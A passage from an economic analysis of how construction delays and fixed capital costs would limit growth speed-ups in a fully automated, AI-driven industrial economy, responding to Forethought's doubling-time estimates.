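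Their result partly supports Forethought, because under full automation machines would do every task, including the human ones that held growth back. Ore, land and construction time would still limit growth.

### Whether AI would shorten the delays

If delays shrink by the same factor as costs, growth speeds up by that factor too. With a one-year delay at the start, cutting both costs and delays tenfold would shorten the doubling time from 19 months to 1.9. If costs fell tenfold but the delay fell only by the square root of ten, to about four months, the doubling time would be 2.9 months. Forethought's argument therefore requires construction times to improve along with costs, but its range for n comes entirely from data on costs and productivity.

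AI could probably remove much of today's delay. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that with better planning, robot crews working day and night could build factories in three to six months, which gives an average delay of two to three months. Builders would also have a strong reason to hurry, because in an economy growing at 80% a year, it would be worth paying almost 50% more for a factory that opened six months sooner.

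But paying more for speed uses up some of the savings from experience. Forethought expects building factories in weeks to cost much more, and thinks it might not be possible without significant technological progress. Some speed gains can also be made only once. A crew that already works every hour of the week can't add another shift, and concrete still needs time to harden. Shortening construction further would require different designs, such as buildings that arrive in finished sections or equipment that can work outdoors.

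Shorter delays would also have less effect if some capital remained expensive. If 20% of the cost stayed fixed, the doubling time could not fall below about seven months with a one-year delay, about four months with a three-month delay, or 2.4 months with no delay.
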